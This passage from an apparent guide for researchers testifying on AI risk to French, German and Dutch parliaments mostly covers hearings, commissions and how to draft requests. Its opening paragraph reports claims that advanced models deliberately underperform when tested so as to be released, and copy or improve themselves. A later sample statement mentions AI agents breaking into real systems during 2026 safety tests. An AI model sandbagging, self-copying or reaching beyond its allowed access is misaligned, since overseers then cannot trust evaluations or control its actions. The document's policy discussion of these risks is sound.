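Grimonpont's claims about the behaviour of advanced models were better supported. He said some could recognise that they were being tested and deliberately do badly if a high score might keep their developers from releasing them. Models could also copy themselves across the internet or improve themselves. He specified that researchers had begun to observe these behaviours, at least under experimental conditions. The safety-test incidents of mid-2026, after he spoke, made his warning more credible.

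He made three recommendations. The EU should strictly enforce its existing laws on AI and online platforms. Governments should fund large AI projects only if they develop safe and reliable systems that serve the common good. And states should negotiate a binding agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to ban uses and capabilities of AI that put other countries at unacceptable risk. The first needs no new law, and parliament can act on the second when it votes on budgets. The third is the most relevant to loss of control, but France would need other governments to agree to it.

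Narassiguin, who chaired the panel, replied that existential risks were still very much present and that people had somewhat neglected them in favour of short-term risks. This was a clear change of tone from the report she had signed. But her next question was about sovereignty, and no member asked Grimonpont about pathogens, self-copying models or his proposed treaty.

He spoke at length only once more, when the discussion turned to training people to use AI. He warned that AI companies like to talk about educating users because it shifts responsibility away from the companies. He argued that teaching 70 million people to use a technology they do not understand is much harder than regulating it.

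Salmon came closest to asking about control. He compared AI in a company to a fox in a henhouse and asked whether regulation would even be possible. He had also asked about the environment, and the three speakers who replied discussed only that and practical uses, such as a project to unjam bottle-recycling machines in supermarkets.

Near the end, Piednoir said he was convinced that nobody could stop AI. He thought Parliament should provide guardrails, for instance against the theft of personal data, but that going further would be unrealistic. He recalled a video about a paperclip factory that had made a strong impression on members in 2024. The video draws on a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys everything else to make more. Grimonpont pointed out that CeSIA had co-produced the video.

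Chatila remarked that the video showed what a stupid AI could do, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature. But the AI in the thought experiment is extremely good at reaching its goal, and the problem is that the goal is bad. The video had reached the members well before anyone from CeSIA testified at this hearing, but they remembered the story rather than the argument.

Andler closed the morning by criticizing the hearing itself. He said everyone present was interested in AI and supported its development, so they tended to convince one another that it would work. He asked OPECST to hear from more people who disagreed. He also said scientists did not fully understand how large language models worked, and therefore knew neither how the models would develop nor all the risks they carried.

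### AI risk as dependence on foreign suppliers

French members were much more willing to ask about dependence on American companies. Françoise Soulié of Hub France IA, an association that promotes AI in business, said large companies now had to ask whether their internet access, cloud storage and customer service would still work if a man in a White House office pressed a "kill switch". Gerbeau described a less visible form of dependence, in which researchers who write their papers with OpenAI's tools give the company access to unfinished work.

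Soulié therefore wanted support for French start-ups so that companies would have a choice. Selma Souihel of Inria added that free, open software was not enough if American or Chinese companies controlled its development. At the 2026 commission of inquiry into France's digital dependence, the rapporteur's questions to Arthur Mensch about the cost of a token were also economic.

These are reasonable questions, but a witness can answer all of them without discussing loss of control. A French model that escapes its developers is no safer than an American one. But dependence does make an unsafe system harder to withdraw. A hospital with only one supplier may keep using a model after its failures are known because it has no replacement. A researcher could use that example to bring safety into a hearing on sovereignty.

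### The Netherlands

Sabatou and his colleagues spent two days in the Netherlands in April 2024, meeting Dutch officials, employers, researchers and staff of the data protection authority. These meetings were not testimony to the Dutch parliament. The lessons they reported in Paris were economic. They said that Dutch researchers move easily between universities and companies, and that the country concentrates on niches because it cannot compete with OpenAI or Nvidia.

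The Tweede Kamer held a round table on the supervision of AI on 10 October 2024 and one on using AI's opportunities on 26 March 2026. Supervision is the better subject for a witness concerned with catastrophic risk, because they can ask which authority would examine the most capable models and who could stop an unsafe one. Claire Martens-America named no speakers in her request for a round table on opportunities, so it is unclear from the request whether she had in mind anyone from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, or the Future of Life Institute.

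Marietje Schaake addressed the Dutch senators in May 2025. Sabatou and colleagues had met her at Stanford a year earlier, but their French report gives only her name and position, in the list at the end.

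## What testimony changes and how researchers can prepare

After a Bundestag hearing on a bill or motion, the committee recommends that the chamber pass, change or reject it. Members can use the testimony in amendments, motions of their own or written questions, which the government has to answer. They may also leave it unused in the published record.

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021) documents one such process. In 2020 the AfD introduced a motion for a central AI research campus modelled on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The research committee took up the motion on 18 November, three weeks after the Enquete commission on AI published its final report, and discussed the report as well. The AfD had concluded from the commission's work that Germany needed a much greater national effort. The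 Left and the Greens, who had sat on the same commission, objected that the motion neglected European cooperation. Every group except the AfD voted to recommend rejecting the motion.

The parties drew opposite conclusions from the same expert work. The final report cannot have inspired the motion, which the chamber had already debated in September.

### Why agreement with an expert proves little

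A parliament may do what an expert advised for reasons other than the advice. If a parliamentary group proposes what its expert recommended, it may have nominated her because she held that view, or both may have taken the idea from somewhere else.

An earlier Enquete commission, on the internet, unanimously recommended that the Bundestag create a permanent committee for internet policy, and the Bundestag later did. The Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), the commission's final report, includes reflections by 15 of the commission's 17 experts. One of them, Jeanette Hofmann, a researcher nominated by the Greens, thought that a permanent committee would certainly be partly a response to the commission. But she thought the Pirate Party's election successes had probably done more to make politicians take the internet seriously.

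Accounts of experts' influence are more convincing when someone saw members change their minds. Hubertus Gersdorf, a professor on the internet commission, recalled a proposal for a "digital eraser", a right to have social networks delete certain data. He said members from all groups came to accept that it conflicted with other people's interest in communicating. He may have overestimated the experts' success. Hofmann's remark that the Social Democrats relied more and more on their expert Wolfgang Schulz is stronger evidence, because she was describing someone else's influence on another party.

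A researcher can check her influence by comparing a bill before and after the hearing. An amendment that contains an unusual detail from her written statement is a good sign. This method misses whatever members removed before publication. The artist and activist padeluun, another expert on the internet commission, complained that outsiders could not see how much he had negotiated out of its drafts.

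### The Enquete commission's recommendations

Three of the AI commission's project groups published preliminary results in December 2019. The health group made ten numbered recommendations, including one that patients should be able to decide against the use of AI. The Greens then sent the government 25 questions, many of them asking what it would do about a particular recommendation, who would be responsible and how much money was available.

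The German government's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) answered all 25 together. The government said it neither acted on preliminary reports nor assessed them in public, because it did not want to pre-empt the final report or the Bundestag's debate. It was already updating its AI strategy and promised that all available reports would feed into the update.

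This was a reasonable answer in April 2020. But by the time the research committee met in November, the final report was out. The government said it saw no need to revise its strategy, only to continue and develop it. According to the committee's record, the government answered questions about research centres, data and cooperation with France. It did not go through the commission's recommendations and say which ones it accepted.

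In the preface to their questions, the Greens claimed that the government had never taken up the internet commission's recommendations either. They were in opposition and had an interest in saying so. But unlike the permanent committee, which the Bundestag could create by itself, most of the commission's other recommendations needed the government's cooperation.

The parties gave the AI commission's report mixed reviews. The CDU/CSU praised its balance and pointed to a survey in which the share of people who saw AI as an opportunity had risen from 48 to 62 percent during the commission's work, though that rise could have had many causes. The FDP complained that the word "risk" appeared twice as often as "opportunity", and that the commission had produced only a PDF that computers could not easily process. The Greens regretted that research had not had its own project group.

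Outside parliament, Bitkom praised the report but rejected calls for a separate AI law, preferring to regulate risky uses through each sector's existing rules. In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the weekly Jungle World, Hoffmann (2020) noted that the commission had failed to agree on the inspection body for algorithms that the Social Democrats wanted. She also wrote that no project group had developed concrete measures. That is too harsh on the health group, though many of its recommendations left the details to others.

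One of the German commission's main ideas, strict requirements only for high-risk uses, largely became law through the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had already proposed this in a white paper in February 2020, eight months before the German report, so the report was not the source of the idea, though it may have strengthened German support for it.

### Dutch motions and the German AI safety institute

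In the Tweede Kamer, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled a motion for AI safety research, and members have repeatedly tabled motions for an AI council. A Dutch motion can ask the government to act but does not bind it. A repeated motion may mean that the earlier one failed, or that the government did too little in response.

These motions can't be linked to testimony by subject alone, because members also hear about AI from campaigners, party colleagues and the press. The reasons, which a Dutch motion normally gives before its request, are better evidence. If a reason repeats a specific finding from a position paper that members had received beforehand, the paper probably contributed to the motion. A general reason, such as the fast development of AI, could have come from any of these sources.

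Germany has begun to set up an AI safety institute. According to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), published on 27 October, the government wanted to build up the institute step by step and had no concrete plans yet for its long-term organisation, staff and funding.

An expert who called for such an institute cannot take credit for it just because it now exists. Britain and France already had public bodies for this work, and the safety-test incidents of mid-2026 gave the government another reason to act. Experts have a better opportunity in the open questions about staff and money. If a witness explains how many people it takes to test one advanced model properly, and the government later adopts her figure and reasoning, her influence will be much easier to trace.

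### What it is like to serve on a commission

The experts on the internet commission had very unequal resources. Bernhard Rohleder, the managing director of Bitkom, spent about two days a week on it and had a team to help him. Alvar Freude, a freelancer without staff, said the practically unpaid work amounted to a full-time job. Markus Beckedahl, who represented civil society, described getting more than 600 pages on a Friday afternoon for a vote on Monday. Before accepting a seat, a researcher from a small AI safety organisation should therefore find out who can help her with drafts.

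The experts also depended on the groups that had nominated them. According to padeluun, they could not even print a document in the Bundestag without going through their group, and the groups expected loyalty in votes. But Freude said the Social Democrats left him free to vote, and Hofmann did not fear punishment if she voted against the Greens. Freude still thought the governing coalition had remarkable control over its own experts. He said some factual errors stayed in the report because the wrong people had asked for a correction.

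Gersdorf suggested letting the experts vote separately from the members of parliament. This would show readers where the experts agreed, whatever the majority decided.

A commission can also drop a study it has agreed to commission. Hofmann reported that the internet commission voted unanimously for a study on copyright, invited bids for it, and cancelled it two sessions later. She was sure the decision to cancel had come from outside the commission. Lothar Schröder, who later served on the AI commission too, said the internet commission had also reversed its decision to pay for a study of how rules on internet traffic would affect jobs. An expert who needs particular evidence should therefore bring it with her if she can.

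Several experts found that politicians behaved very differently in front of cameras. Christof Weinhardt, a professor, said that on camera everyone had to speak and nobody could depart from the party's opinion. The smaller project groups mostly met without cameras, and Schulz was surprised by how willing people there were to give up a position when they heard a good argument. Most committee hearings are streamed, so a member who attacks a witness in a hearing may be more open to her argument in a conversation afterwards.

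Schröder thought the internet commission had come too late, because the parties were already fighting over many of its subjects. Freude likewise found it easiest to reach good results where no party had yet taken a position. This is a reason to testify about loss of control early, before views on safety tests become a matter of party loyalty.

### Preparing testimony

A witness should first answer the question that the committee asked. The internet commission's report covered every item in its founding resolution, even though Schulz would have preferred to concentrate on the essentials. A hearing's list of questions similarly shapes what the hearing covers. Someone who wants loss of control on the list should talk to a parliamentary group before the committee settles it. After that, she can still connect her subject to one of the questions.

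She should also put her request near the top of her written statement. Weinhardt recalled that the commission spent so long describing technology, society and the law that it often had too little time for recommendations. A witness who spends four of her five minutes explaining how language models work can likewise have too little time for her request.

A researcher should ask a parliament for something it can decide. That rules out a national ban on releasing the most capable models, since the EU regulates those. But a national parliament decides on budgets and can question ministers, including about the position they take in Brussels. She could ask the Bundestag to fund more staff for the AI safety institute, for example.

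She can also ask for figures. Schröder and Andrea Martin of IBM, who both served on the AI commission, wrote in a chapter of *Künstliche Intelligenz* by Fregin, Levels and colleagues (2020) that the government should define success for its AI strategy and then measure it. Members can press for that without passing a law. Asking for figures also makes it harder for the government to reply that work is under way.

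Witnesses should state evidence and forecasts in separate sentences. Rohleder said that much of the internet commission's report would be out of date when it appeared, because mobile networks had improved so quickly since the commission worked on its broadband advice. AI changes even faster, so a witness should name the model that researchers tested and the date of the test, and then say what she expects of newer models and why.

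A witness should tell the committee what researchers disagree about. Schulz was surprised to learn that describing reality could be a political decision. The internet commission could not settle whether the network had bottlenecks, and the answer affected which rules seemed necessary. If a witness hides a factual dispute, members who want a different policy will probably find it anyway.

Disclosing funding protects the witness as well as the committee. In its motion for a research campus, the AfD argued that the government's policy of spreading research money across many places was based on advice from the institutions that would benefit. This made the advice easy to dismiss without proving it wrong. A witness should name her funders and the group that nominated her before anyone else does. Giving reasons that people can check without trusting her also helps.

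A witness on AI risk should expect some hostile questions, including a version of the FDP's complaint that experts talk too much about risks and too little about opportunities. She could answer that a hospital can use an AI system with more confidence if someone independent has tried to make it fail. Other questions will have nothing to do with her work. When the research committee discussed the AI commission's report, members also argued about an AfD minority opinion on the intelligence of asylum seekers. If she is asked about something like that, she can say it is outside her field.

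Simply opposing a proposal is rarely enough. Freude found that most people outside politics did not realise they also had to offer alternatives and background. He said offering both had worked against plans to block websites.

After the session, the witness should check the record, send the committee any figures she promised and correct any she got wrong. A page with the claim, the source and the request is more useful than another long paper. Staff are worth contacting too. Hofmann worked closely with the Green group's staff member for the commission, and said both had learned a lot from each other. In Germany, a researcher should keep the lobbying rules in mind before she presses members for an amendment.

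### Two ways of raising extreme risk

Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who has given oral evidence to a British parliamentary committee, argues in his published work that people will not be able to control superintelligent AI. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German institute that studies digital society, expressed scepticism about superintelligence in a 2026 statement to a German state parliament.

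Yampolskiy's position has the advantage of being clear. If he is right, better tests will not be enough, and governments should stop companies from building superintelligence. But members who doubt that it is possible may dismiss the rest of his argument, and those who believe him may see little that their own committee can do.

A sceptical statement is easier for a committee to use because it directs attention to existing systems. But it may lead members to conclude that loss of control is science fiction too. The AI commission made a similar mistake when it set aside human-level AI.

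A witness can avoid both problems by starting with what AI agents have already done. She can still share her view of superintelligence. If a member asks whether AI could cause human extinction, she should say what she thinks and how sure she is. But her request should also make sense to a member who considers extinction very unlikely.

### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose Nora Lindt, the fictional researcher who tests whether people can stop AI systems, has written this for the Bundestag:

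> AI is developing at breathtaking speed and could soon slip out of our control. Politicians must act before it is too late.

A member can agree with every word and do nothing. Lindt does not say which systems she means, how she knows or what the committee should do. She could write this instead:

> AI agents sometimes take harmful steps that their developers did not intend. In mid-2026, several AI systems got into real computer systems during safety tests. We do not know how often this would happen in ordinary use, or whether people could always stop a more capable agent. I expect the danger to grow as agents improve, but other researchers disagree about how quickly. I ask the committee to have the government report, by June 2027, how many people at the German AI safety institute can test such agents and how many it needs.

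The second version is longer but still takes less than a minute to read aloud. Its first two sentences describe incidents that members can check. The forecast comes later, and Lindt marks it as her own. Even a member who rejects the forecast can support the request, because the incidents are reason enough to ask who can test these systems.

She has also left out her main demand, compulsory external tests before release. She can make it in her written statement and acknowledge that it is mainly a matter for the EU. If a member asks what she would do were the decision hers alone, she should state the demand aloud.

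### When the decision has already been made

Some researchers may not want to testify because their presence could lend credibility to a decision the majority has already taken. The internet commission's record partly supports this concern. Freude said that its project groups mostly did not discuss recommendations from outside the governing coalition. The commission also called the public its "18th expert" and invited people to comment online, but Hofmann had no time to use their suggestions and came to see the arrangement as more of a ritual.

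One reply is that declining to testify rarely stops the decision. The group will probably nominate someone else, and companies and associations with paid staff will still send their views. Annette Mühlberg, a union expert who chaired one of the internet commission's project groups, warned of this imbalance between lobbyists and independent experts.

Testimony can also matter later. The FDP thought one good result of the AI commission was that every parliamentary group now had someone who had seriously studied AI. Such members may remember an argument when an accident or an election changes what is possible. Minority opinions can also remain useful. Freude advised people to read those of the internet commission because they contained some of the clearest recommendations.

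These replies are strongest for a hearing, where the witness has no vote and can write in her first paragraph that she opposes the bill. They are weaker for an Enquete commission, where experts vote on the report. As a commission member, padeluun sometimes voted for a text that many people found too weak, in return for changes that outsiders could not see. An expert who joins a commission should decide early what she will not vote for, and explain her compromises in public. If a committee invites an expert only days before the final vote and will not publish her written statement, she can reasonably decline and publish it herself.
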